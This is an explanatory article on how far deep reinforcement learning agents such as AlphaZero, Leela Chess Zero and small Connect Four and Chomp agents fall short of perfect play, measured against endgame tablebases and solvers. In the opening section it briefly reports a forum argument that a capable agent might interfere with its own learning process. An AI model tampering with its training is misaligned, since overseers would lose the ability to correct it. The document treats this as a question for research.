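# How close deep reinforcement learning agents come to the best possible performance

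## The question, and four ways to measure how good an agent is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number its designers assign to outcomes they want, such as points in a video game or a win at chess. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the part that learns. The method produced the Atari-playing programs of the 2010s, AlphaZero in board games and AlphaStar in the strategy game StarCraft II, and developers now train language models with it. The resulting agents often beat the best humans, but that doesn't show that they come close to the best possible play, and for most tasks nobody knows what the best possible play is.

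The question came up in an argument about AI safety. In December 2022 LawrenceC posted *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, a summary of one theory of how training forms an agent's values, on the forum LessWrong. One reader commented that agents surely maximise reward in the situations they met in training, whatever they do elsewhere, because training selects for that. Another commenter, apparently Alex Turner, one of the theory's developers, flatly disagreed. The commenter asked "is AlphaZero playing perfect chess?" and wrote that agents miss expert tricks, die in video games, and presumably miss glitches that are hard to stumble on.

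The reply left that question open. Answering it takes some vocabulary first, and then a decision about what to compare the agent with.

### How an agent learns

In an invented game with two rooms, the agent starts in room A. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives no points and leads to room B. In room B, the left door gives 10 points and the right door gives none, and either one ends the game.

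The rooms are the states, the doors are the actions, and the points are the reward. One play-through is an episode, and the total reward an agent collects in it is the return. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving every action a probability. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π from the start of an episode. An optimal policy maximizes J(π). In the two-room game, the optimal policy is to go right, then left, for a return of 10. Many formulations also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay, so delay has no effect on the reward when γ = 1.

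Most learning methods also use a value function, which gives the return an agent can expect from a given state onward if it keeps following its policy. An action value (or Q-value) is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy. Suppose the agent picks doors by tossing a coin, so that it averages 5 points from room B. In room A, the left door then has an action value of 1 and the right door an action value of 5, so the better door has the higher value even under this poor policy.

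But the agent has to find those numbers out. If it happens to open the left door first, earns its point, and from then on always takes the door with the best record, it will never see room B. It will keep earning 1 point a game, 9 points short. Exploration means trying actions that the policy does not currently prefer. Without it, training can't correct a preference for the worse action because, as a reply under LawrenceC's post puts it, training doesn't update the agent on things that never happened.

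For two rooms, a table with four entries holds everything the agent has to learn. Chess and nearly all video games have far too many states for a table. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network, which takes a description of the state and computes the numbers that the table would have stored. This lets the agent apply experience from one state to similar states it has never met. But changing the network to improve its output for one state also changes its output for others, sometimes for the worse.

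Two algorithms come up often in this subject. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the action value of every available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, trains a network that outputs the action probabilities directly. After each batch of play, it raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. It also limits how much any single update can change these probabilities.

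AlphaZero uses its own method, which adds search to learning. DeepMind (2018), the laboratory that built it, describes a network that starts with random moves and improves by playing against itself (self-play).

### Four yardsticks

Agents are usually compared with expert humans. This comparison is easy to understand and attracts press coverage, but it measures the agent against human skill, which varies between games. For some games the human standard is a very good player, and for others it is a tester with a couple of hours' practice.

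A harder test is to compare the agent's score with the best on record, by any person or program. The best possible score is at least as high as that record, and perhaps much higher.

A more unusual measure compares the agent only with its own best experience, meaning the highest returns it produced at any point in training. An agent that once scored 80 and now averages 40 has lost, or never properly learned, the behavior that earned the 80.

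The fourth measure compares the agent with the optimum, the expected return of an optimal policy. This requires knowing what optimal play is, which usually takes an oracle, a program or table that gives the provably best move in a position. Oracles exist only for tasks small enough to work through completely. Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables for 155 benchmark tasks (67 from Atari games, 55 levels from a collection called Procgen and 33 small grid worlds), some with tens of millions of states. They shortened some tasks to keep the tables manageable.

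A program can play better than any human and still fall short of perfect play. Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnichev used a supercomputer at Moscow State University to compute perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. Chess programs of the time had been beating the world's best humans for years. But according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017), some of the wins in the tables take more than 500 moves, many of which none of those programs would have found without the tables.

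The tables ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so they describe a slightly different game from the one played in tournaments. The return in chess depends only on the result, so a program loses nothing by winning in 90 moves instead of 40, but letting a won position become a draw lowers its return. *truth from zero* asked how often AlphaZero's network, combined with its search, would find the full truth in such positions, which is a testable form of the question from the comment thread.

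### Splitting the gap into parts

The optimality gap is the optimal policy's expected return minus the trained agent's. We can't tell from a gap of 60 points, for example, what went wrong. Separating two ceilings on performance helps identify the cause.

The skill ceiling is the highest return that any agent could get in a task. In a task without chance, an optimal policy reaches it every time. The architecture ceiling is the highest expected return that any setting of a given network's weights could produce, so training cannot raise the agent's expected return above it.

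Go back to the two rooms, and suppose the network receives the same input in both, as if the agent had a camera too blurry to tell them apart. It must then use the same probabilities in both. Call the probability of choosing the right door p. The agent earns 1 point if it goes left at once, with probability 1 − p, and 10 points if it goes right and then left, with probability p(1 − p). Its expected return is therefore

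(1 − p) + 10p(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 + 10p),

which is highest at p = 0.45, where it comes to 3.025. The skill ceiling is 10 and the architecture ceiling is about 3. Perfect training would still leave this agent 7 points short.

With both ceilings in hand, the gap splits into three pieces:

optimality gap = (optimum − architecture ceiling) + (architecture ceiling − best experience) + (best experience − learned policy)

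The intermediate terms cancel, so the pieces always add up to the whole gap. In an invented example, the optimum is 100, the network could reach 95, the best the agent did in training was 80, and its final policy averages 40. The gap is 5 + 15 + 40 = 60.

In that case a bigger network could recover at most 5 points. Another 15 were lost to poor exploration, because the agent never found the behaviour that earns them. The remaining 40 were lost because the agent produced episodes worth 80 but training didn't make it repeat them reliably. Someone who saw only the total gap of 60 points might well try a larger network, which would leave most of the gap in place.

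The middle piece of the split can be negative, because best experience records particular episodes while the architecture ceiling is an average over many, and a lucky episode can beat the average. The agent with the blurry camera, playing at p = 0.45, goes right and then left in about a quarter of its games and scores 10. Its best experience is then 10 and its architecture ceiling is 3.025, which makes the middle piece about −7. The pieces still add up, but the −7 reflects luck rather than a surplus of exploration. Averaging over a batch of the agent's best episodes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because selecting the best episodes also selects for luck.

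The architecture ceiling is also very hard to establish for a sizeable network, because it would mean searching every possible setting of the weights. In practice, researchers can often measure only the last piece, or the last piece and everything above it combined.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have proved that tabular reinforcement learning methods eventually learn an optimal policy, which gives a reasonable basis for expecting no gap between deep agents and the best possible performance.

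Value iteration is the simplest of them. It assumes that the rules of the task are known, keeps one value for each state, and repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the next state's value. If the two-room table starts at zero, the first sweep gives room B a value of 10 and room A a value of only 1, because room B's value was still zero when the sweep began. The second sweep raises room A to 10, and after that nothing changes. An agent that acts on the finished table goes right, then left. In tasks with no fixed end and a discount factor γ below 1, every sweep shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, fifty sweeps shrink it to at most about half a per cent of its original size.

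In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner illustrates this with a drug on the other side of the world that has an enormous reward. Enough sweeps will carry its value back to wherever the agent is, and the agent will set off to get the drug.

Q-learning does without the rules. It learns action values from experience, and after taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, it moves one table entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

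Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

α is the step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.5, and the table already holds the correct value of 10 for the left door in room B. Opening the right door in room A then raises that door's entry from 0 to 5, opening it again raises the entry to 7.5, and so on towards 10. The proof that the whole table converges requires that every action is tried infinitely often in every state, that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that the task's rules do not change.

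Most of this no longer holds in deep reinforcement learning. A network has no separate entry for each state, so correcting the estimate for one state can make the estimate for another worse, and in some small worked examples the estimates grow without limit. For PPO and similar algorithms, the theory of gradient methods generally gives weaker guarantees to begin with. At best, they settle where no small change to the weights would help, which may be far from the optimum. In self-play, the opponent changes as the agent learns, so the task changes too.

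Exploring by trying everything repeatedly is harmless in a two-room game but impossible in chess. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in the physical world, an AI that tried every action even once would quickly destroy itself. In the thread under LawrenceC's post, Turner also doubted that "running until convergence" always describes a definite limit, because infinite data can contain different experiences in any proportion and a capable enough agent might interfere with its own learning process.

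Laidlaw and colleagues put a lower bound on how much experience exploration can take in the worst case. A deterministic task with A actions and T steps has A^T possible action sequences, and only one of them may earn any reward. They prove that for any learning algorithm, some task requires at least T(⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1) steps of experience before the algorithm has an even chance of returning an optimal policy. With 18 actions, the most in any of their tasks, and an episode of only ten steps, that is about 18 trillion steps.

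Real tasks are mostly easier. Of the 155 tasks with complete tables, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 within 5 million steps, though no theorem guaranteed that it would. It succeeded much more often when the best actions also had the highest values under a purely random policy, as they do in the two-room game. PPO solved 80 of the 104 tasks with this property and 15 of the 51 without it. When a task lacks it, random play can make the best choice look worse than another. For example, if room B had twenty doors, with the 10 points behind only one, random play there would average half a point, less than the sure point in room A.

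The 95 successes are good evidence that deep reinforcement learning can reach optimal performance on real benchmarks. However, these tasks have no chance events and their episodes last only 10 to 200 steps, while a full Atari game can last many thousands. A policy that misses the optimum by a single point counts as a failure, just like one that learned nothing, so the other 60 tasks may include small gaps as well as large ones.

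## Chess: AlphaZero and Leela against perfect endgame play

Researchers have checked the moves of a program built on AlphaZero's method against tables of perfect endgame play. The results depend heavily on how the method divides the work between a neural network and a search.

### How AlphaZero learns and picks a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a chess position s and produces two outputs. The policy output p gives every move a probability. The value output v is a single number that estimates the result for the player to move, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

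AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search, called a simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree and includes its value in the running average of every move on the path that led there.

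A formula decides which move each simulation follows. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, write it as

choose the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a),

where U(s, a) = C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through move a. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave move a, N(s) is the number of visits to position s, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to move a. C(s) sets the amount of exploration and grows slowly as the search goes on.

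In an invented position with 100 visits and C = 1.5, move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value Q of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 19 visits and a Q of 0.05. U is about 0.11 for A and 0.23 for B, so Q + U is 0.21 for A and 0.28 for B. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though A has the better average so far. As visits increase, U shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q.

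When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training it adds randomness, because otherwise it would keep playing the same games. It mixes noise into the network's probabilities, and for the first 30 moves of a game it picks each move at random, favouring those with more visits.

AlphaZero plays both sides of its training games this way. Every position from a game then comes with two targets, the share of visits π that the search gave to each move and the final result z. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

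l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term shrinks as the value output gets closer to the real result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visit frequencies. The third penalizes large weights, and the constant c sets how strongly.

Most of the improvement comes from a loop between the network and the search. The search looks ahead, so it usually chooses a better move than the network's first guess. Training shifts the network's guess towards that move, and the next search starts from a better guess. But the training targets all come from the program's own games, so the network isn't trained on kinds of positions that never turn up in those games.

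Silver and colleagues trained the network for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using 5,000 specialised chips to play the games. Even the finished network depends heavily on search. Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero loses about 1,000 Elo points if it plays straight from the policy output, without searching. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 1,000 predicts winning nearly every game.

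### From Stockfish 8 to the engines of 2026

In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament for chess programs. Each program had a minute per move. AlphaZero won 25 games and drew 25 as White, won 3 and drew 47 as Black, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

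An unbeaten score is weaker evidence of near-perfect play than it looks. Experts generally believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they're right, a program can make mistakes and still go unbeaten, as long as its opponent can't punish them. It can also let won positions slip into draws and remain unbeaten.

Volunteers later rebuilt the method as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that trains on donated computing power. By 2020 it had passed AlphaZero's published strength. Leela won TCEC Season 17, then lost the Season 18 final to Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*.

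Stockfish has won every season since. In the six finals from Season 23 to Season 28, Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 (Blass, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). Leela didn't reach the final in Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026. Stockfish won that final 59 to 41 against Reckless, a relative newcomer (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela reportedly scored 50% against Stockfish earlier that season, but Blass gives this little weight because they played so few games.

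Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which examines far more positions than AlphaZero's search and discards lines that can't affect the choice of move. Since version 12 it has evaluated positions with its own network, which is much smaller and faster than Leela's. So Leela, which follows AlphaZero's method, falls somewhat short of the best score on record. Match results can't measure how far either program is from perfect play.

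### Counting mistakes with a tablebase

An endgame tablebase is an oracle for positions with few pieces. To build one, a program lists every legal position, marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move, and works backwards. It marks a position as a win if any move leads to a lost position, and as a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The calculation is much like value iteration in the two-room game, but on a far larger table.

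With the finished table, a researcher can give an engine any position the table covers and look up whether its move keeps the result of perfect play, without relying on human judgment.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on the non-trivial endings with three and four pieces, kings included. They kept only the positions where the available moves lead to different results, about 20.7 million in all, since no mistake is possible in the others. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so Leela didn't have to find the quickest win.

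The team compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one had started from random play and gone through only 60 updates. The strong one was the best the run had produced by May 2021, but it was somewhat larger, so training may not explain the whole difference between them. Each network played with and without search.

With three pieces, the strong network alone made 5 mistakes in 54,031 positions, all in king and pawn against king. Searching with 400 simulations removed all five. The table gives the number of mistakes with four pieces. Its last column comes from Haque's master's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021).

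| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong network alone | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
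| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across all six endings, the weak network alone makes a mistake in 10% of positions and the strong network alone in 0.23%. With 400 simulations, the strong network makes 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. With 1,600 simulations, it makes 89, or about one in 232,000.

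With search during play, the network's endgame play is very close to perfect, and the search accounts for most of the final improvement. Without it, the trained network made tens of thousands of mistakes in endgames that a tablebase plays without error.

### When search helps and when it hurts

One position that Haque and colleagues examined has a king and queen on each side, with Black to move. Moving the queen to g1 wins, while moving it to a1 draws. The network's policy output is slightly higher for the drawing move, at 0.107 against 0.097. But its value output is 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move. After a few simulations the winning move has the higher average value, and Leela plays it. A value of 0.35 is far too low for a won game, but it only has to be higher than the other move's value for Leela to choose correctly between the two.

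In another position, search makes Leela's play worse. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. This time the policy output is slightly higher for the winning move, at 0.356 against 0.348, so the network alone would play it. But the value output is higher for the drawing move, at 0.146 against 0.105. With 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations, Leela plays the drawing move.

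The search must look many moves ahead to see that the pawn push wins. Both pawns promote to queens, then White's new queen gives a series of checks that force the black king into line with the black queen, and White captures the queen. The network's values stay close to a draw until around White's eighth move, the last of those checks, when they jump above 0.99. The search gets deep enough at about 2,200 simulations, and Leela plays the winning move from 2,700 onwards.

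Haque traces errors like this one to the selection formula. As visits accumulate, U shrinks and selection depends mostly on Q, an average of value outputs. If the value output is wrong across a whole branch, more search at first only adds more wrong values to that average. In one five-piece position, Leela chose a winning move for its first 36 simulations, then preferred drawing moves until it had run 80,187.

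### More pieces, more mistakes

Haque's thesis extends the test to one five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen, using a random 1% sample of positions. The strong network's error rate on the 830,716 positions that qualified was 1.86% without search, 0.086% with 400 simulations and 0.028% with 1,600. The rate without search is about 8 times the average for four-piece endings, and the rate with 1,600 simulations is more than 60 times the four-piece average with the same search.

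That increase is partly due to the choice of ending. Haque chose queen and rook against queen because it contains very long wins, which are hard for people, so other five-piece endings may well be easier for Leela.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, covers a wider range of endings, including six five-piece endings in which Black has only a king and a pawn. It compares the moves that Leela 0.29 and Stockfish 15.1 prefer without search. Across all the endings, Leela's network chose a wrong move in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, against 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish's. Bishop and knight against pawn was especially hard, with Leela's network missing 3.4% of the wins and Stockfish's missing 4.3%.

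Some of Stockfish's mistakes were odd by human standards. With queen and rook against a pawn, a human player would usually take the pawn if it was under attack. But the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions where Stockfish missed a win, compared with 57.5% of those where it kept the win.

These rates come from both programs playing below full strength. The team set both to an Elo of 2850 to make the comparison fair, and Leela's network then made 173 mistakes with a queen against a bare king, an ending in which Haque's strong network made none. In four sets of four-piece positions, the team also let both programs search 400 positions, and they made far fewer mistakes and the difference between them narrowed.

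### Why rare positions cause trouble

Haque found that the errors of Leela's network without search depended more on how rare a type of position was than on how long the win was. The thesis sorts positions by decision depth, which for a won position is the number of moves to checkmate with best play, counting each side's moves separately. The error rate was highest at depths that contain few positions, including shallow depths where the win is short. In queen against rook, where only about 3% of positions are draws, the strong network got 2% of the draws and 0.15% of the wins wrong.

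Leela immediately found the right move in the longest win of the five-piece ending, which takes 131 moves, counting each side's moves separately. One success is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other results.

The training loop may explain this. Each position in the training data adds its own term to the loss, so a change to the weights that improves the network's predictions for a thousand similar positions can lower the total loss even if it worsens them for an unusual one. Zahavy and colleagues point out that as an agent grows confident about the best moves, it also stops reaching the positions that follow from bad ones, so it gets less practice in them.

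This explanation is incomplete, though. Haque counted how common positions are in the tablebase, but left for future work the question of how often they came up in Leela's training games. The two probably go together. With a search of 400 simulations, the remaining mistakes no longer track rarity, and in queen against rook they occur only at greater depths.

A low error rate can still cost a lot over a whole game. Call a move critical if at least one of the available moves would worsen the result. If an engine errs on a fraction e of critical moves, and its errors are independent of one another, it gets through n of them without a mistake with probability

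(1 − e)ⁿ.

In the five-piece ending, the strong network alone has an error rate e of 1.86%, so it plays 50 critical moves in a row perfectly only 39% of the time. With 1,600 simulations, e falls to 0.028% and the probability rises to about 98.6%. Reaching 99% would require an error rate of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

Real games don't meet the independence assumption, because an engine that misjudges one position will often misjudge the next, nearly identical one. A clever opponent might also steer towards positions that the engine handles badly. But the tablebase tests weight every position equally, while the return depends only on positions the engine actually reaches, so a mistake in an ending that its own play always avoids doesn't lower its return. The formula shows how fast small errors can add up, but it can't convert a tablebase error rate into an optimality gap.

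### Positions that people solve and AlphaZero misses

Chess players have collected positions that fool computers, and Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AlphaZero on them. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed the best-known one. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns, yet the position is a draw. The pawns wall in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can keep moving the king along light squares forever. A small version of AlphaZero evaluated this position as a win before searching and as a loss afterwards.

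The researchers used two sets of such puzzles. The Penrose set has 53 positions, many of them variations on a theme, and a program passes if its estimate of the result is close enough to the truth. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, and a program must find every move of the solution. With 100 million simulations per position, the full AlphaZero solved 45% of the Penrose set and 30% of the Challenge set. According to Zahavy and colleagues, humans can solve most of these puzzles despite being weaker players.

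People picked these positions because computers fail on them, so the scores don't measure how often AlphaZero goes wrong in ordinary games. The weakness also isn't unique to reinforcement learning, since Stockfish 15, with 20 minutes a move, solved 57% and 51%.

With a million simulations, the small version initially solved 4% of the Penrose set and 12% of the Challenge set. The researchers then retrained it, starting half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions without showing it any solutions. After that, it solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the Challenge set. Further changes that made it explore more, such as starting some games from the middle of a solution, raised the Challenge score to 94%.

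The network failed on these puzzles because ordinary self-play hadn't given it the right experience. Its architecture can't have been the limit, since the network was the same size throughout.

However, its learning was narrow. When the researchers trained it on part of the Penrose set and tested it on the rest, which contained variations of the same positions, it solved 88% of the test puzzles. When they held out Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only 12% of that family. Practice on other blocked positions hadn't taught it the general idea of a fortress, the chess term for a setup that a stronger army can't break into.

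Zahavy and colleagues also tried to give AlphaZero more varied experience without training it on the puzzles. They trained a team of ten players inside one network, with an extra input identifying the player. Nine earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the others, and the tenth played only to win. Together, the ten played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

On puzzles, every player searches the position, and a rule then picks one player's answer, mainly by how highly that player rates its own move. The team solved 42% of the Challenge set, up from 30% for the single AlphaZero, and 50% of the Penrose set, up from 45%. On a set of 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, the team solved 78%, up from 66%. At least one player found the solution to 84% of that last set, so the rule sometimes picked a wrong answer when another player had the right one.

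The team also beat the single AlphaZero in fast games of 400 simulations a move, starting from 74 chosen openings. The team's strongest player was about 30 Elo better. Choosing the best player for each opening, based on results from other games with the same opening, raised the lead to 50 Elo, a score of 57%. The same amount of self-play could therefore have produced better chess than AlphaZero's standard training did.

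### The opening and middlegame

Tablebases stop at seven pieces, and a game of chess begins with 32, so they can't be used to check moves made with more than seven pieces on the board. The error rates for three, four and five pieces don't show what the rate would be with more. Extra pieces create more ways to go wrong, but in many positions they may also create more moves that preserve the result.

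Match results can still prove that an engine made a mistake, even when nobody can identify the move. In TCEC finals, the two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. If the opening is a forced win for White, a perfect player would win with White and at worst lose with Black. If the opening is a draw, a perfect player would lose neither game. Either way it would score at least one point out of two, so an engine that scores less must have made at least one mistake.

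By this test, neither finalist of 2025 was perfect. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish beat Leela with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. A single pair of games can add at most two to the 15-win margin, so Leela must have lost at least eight of the 50 pairs. One of those losing pairs included a loss on time, probably because of a bug. Leela also won a few pairs, so Stockfish made mistakes too. The colour swap also applies to the single AlphaZero that scored 43% against the team.

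The engines did not choose these openings, however. The African Chess Confederation explained in its report on the Season 23 final that engines had become so good that organisers needed openings heavily biased towards one side to separate them. Leela won a 200-game match in 2020 by 106 to 94, but only 26 of the games had a winner (Doggers, 2020, *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*). Tournament results also hide some endgame errors, because organisers can stop a game once a tablebase settles it. They did so in 24% of the games in the Season 25 final (*Season 25 superfinal statistics*, 2023).

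We would expect this many draws if top engines seldom make a losing mistake from a fair start. We would also expect them if the engines share weaknesses, since a game can be drawn because both programs miss the same winning idea or because each fails to exploit the other's mistake. Zahavy and colleagues take the leading engines' steady improvement from season to season as a sign that play hasn't reached its limit.

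If chess is a draw with perfect play, an engine that never loses from the starting position does as well as perfect play could guarantee. Top engines may be very close to this against any opponent they're likely to meet. Choosing correctly in every position is much harder, and Leela makes mistakes even with four pieces on the board.

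## Connect Four, Chomp and Nim: games whose best moves are known

Researchers can use tablebases to check a chess program's moves only after most of the pieces have been captured. In some smaller games, the best moves are known for every position, so researchers can check a whole game and see whether an agent keeps the result it could have forced from the start.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested small versions of AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp. Ordinary self-play training never produced a perfect game of Connect Four and produced perfect games of Chomp only on square boards.

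### The games and their oracles

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four in a line wins. Public tables cover every position, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) uses them as its oracle. Kong and colleagues instead used a program by Pascal Pons that searches to the end of the game and scores each move. A positive score means a win, zero a draw and a negative score a loss. The further the score is from zero, the sooner the game ends. A score of 1 means the player wins with their last disc, 2 with their second-to-last, and so on.

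On the empty board, the middle column scores 1 and every other column scores less. Every winning move scores at least 1, so the middle column is the only winning first move.

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares whose top-left square is poisoned. On each turn, a player picks a square and removes it along with everything between it and the bottom-right corner. Whoever takes the poisoned square loses.

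The first player can always win Chomp if the board has more than one square. Suppose that opening with just the bottom-right square were a mistake. The second player would then have a winning reply. Played as an opening move, that reply would also remove the bottom-right square and leave the same position, so the first player could have won by opening with it. This argument proves that a winning first move exists without identifying it.

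Chomp is an impartial game, meaning both players always have the same moves available, unlike in chess, where each player may move only their own pieces. Every position in an impartial game has a Grundy number, the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that isn't the Grundy number of any position one move away. The player to move is losing exactly when this number is 0. The poisoned square alone has the number 0. A row of two squares can only become that single square, so its number is 1. An L of three squares can only become a line of two, whose number is 1, so the L has the number 0 and the player to move is losing. The Chomp oracle repeats this calculation for larger boards and treats any move to a position with the number 0 as a best move.

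### Sixty games in each setting

Kong and colleagues trained three kinds of agent. The plain agent follows AlphaZero's method, in which search and self-play supply all the training targets. The multi-frame agent, which they tested only on Chomp, sees the two previous positions as well as the current one. The labelled agent gets help from the oracle during training, through an extra term in its loss:

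loss = policy loss + value loss + λ · oracle loss.

The oracle loss is small when the network's policy output favours the moves the oracle rates best, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The search does not use the oracle, and the agent plays without it after training.

For each setting, the team took 60 self-play games from three training runs and checked every move against the oracle. In Chomp, they scored only moves from winning positions, because no move from a lost position is right or wrong. They also tested positions reached by random legal moves.

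| Game | Agent | Perfect games | Moves matching the oracle | Random positions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Labelled | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Multi-frame | 0 of 60 | 48.3% | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Labelled | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
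| Chomp 10×11 | Multi-frame | 0 of 60 | 46.3% | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Labelled | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

On both rectangular boards, the plain agent made a wrong first move in all 60 games. Its play usually became reliable only near the end, when few squares were left.

Results were much better on the square boards, although the evidence is one game on 9×9 and one on 10×10. In both, the plain agent opened by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves an L with two equal arms. The first player can then win by always shortening one arm by as much as the opponent has just shortened the other. The agent did this until the opponent had to take the poison.

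That strategy needs very little knowledge. After the diagonal opening on 9×9, only about 80 of the board's 49,000 positions can arise. On 10×11, the only winning first move removes 72 of the 110 squares, and about 2,600 of 353,000 positions can follow it. On 9×10, the two winning first moves remove only nine and six squares, and about 90,000 of the 92,000 positions remain possible after either one. This may explain why the labelled agent played perfectly on 10×11 but not on 9×10.

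The 34 correct answers out of 34 on 9×10 can be consistent with the 26 imperfect games on the same board because the sample is small. An agent that erred in 4% of winning positions would still get all 34 right a quarter of the time. It would also play about half of its games imperfectly if each contained 19 such positions, which is roughly the average here.

### What the perfect games prove

The labelled agent and the plain agent have the same network and search, so some setting of the weights lets this network and search play 60 perfect games of 10×11 Chomp, but ordinary self-play didn't find it. The plain agent's failure on that board must therefore come from its training, not from too small a network. The problem could be the positions it reached or what it learned from them. Comparing the agent with its best experience doesn't show which, because one side wins every self-play game of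 Chomp however badly both sides play.

The 60 games don't prove that the labelled agent would beat every defence, because it played them against itself. It also chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions on the same board.

The inference also doesn't hold for Connect Four. Oracle labels improved play and delayed the first mistake from about the first or second move to about the sixth, but no game was perfect. The network may have been too small, the training too short, or the labels too few for the number of positions.

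### How much the Connect Four result depends on the test

Pons's scores are higher for faster wins and slower losses, so a move can fail this test without changing who wins. The endgame tests of Leela counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the result.

One of the plain agent's Connect Four games, which Kong and colleagues print in full, shows how much the oracle's speed criterion matters. The oracle marks 8 of the game's 39 moves as wrong. Three of those only made a win slower or a loss faster, but the other five changed the result, including the first move, which turned a won game into a lost one. Judged by results alone, 87% of the agent's moves were right instead of 79%, which is still far from perfect. Chomp doesn't have this problem because its oracle ignores speed.

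The training runs were also short. Connect Four agents played 14,000 games, in 20 rounds of 700, and Chomp agents played 7,000, far less training than DeepMind gave AlphaZero in chess. The training losses had levelled off, so longer runs might not have helped much, but the team didn't test them or larger networks. They tested only the final network from each run.

Other Connect Four projects have had better results with AlphaZero's method. In *Frontier Coding Agents Can Now Implement an AlphaZero Self-Play Machine Learning Pipeline*, Baybar, jsherwood and Kaplan gave coding agents (language models that write and run programs) three hours to build a version for Connect Four. According to *Connect Four AlphaZero from Scratch*, a summary of that work, the program written by Claude Opus 4.7 moved first in eight games against Pons's solver and won seven. If the solver played at full strength,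 the program can't have given away the win in those seven games.

*AlphaZero*, a course project's website, reports that an agent trained on a single consumer graphics card scored 50% against a perfect solver. That is the highest possible score when the players take turns going first, because the solver wins every game it starts. So self-play in Connect Four doesn't inevitably lead to the plain agent's bad first moves.

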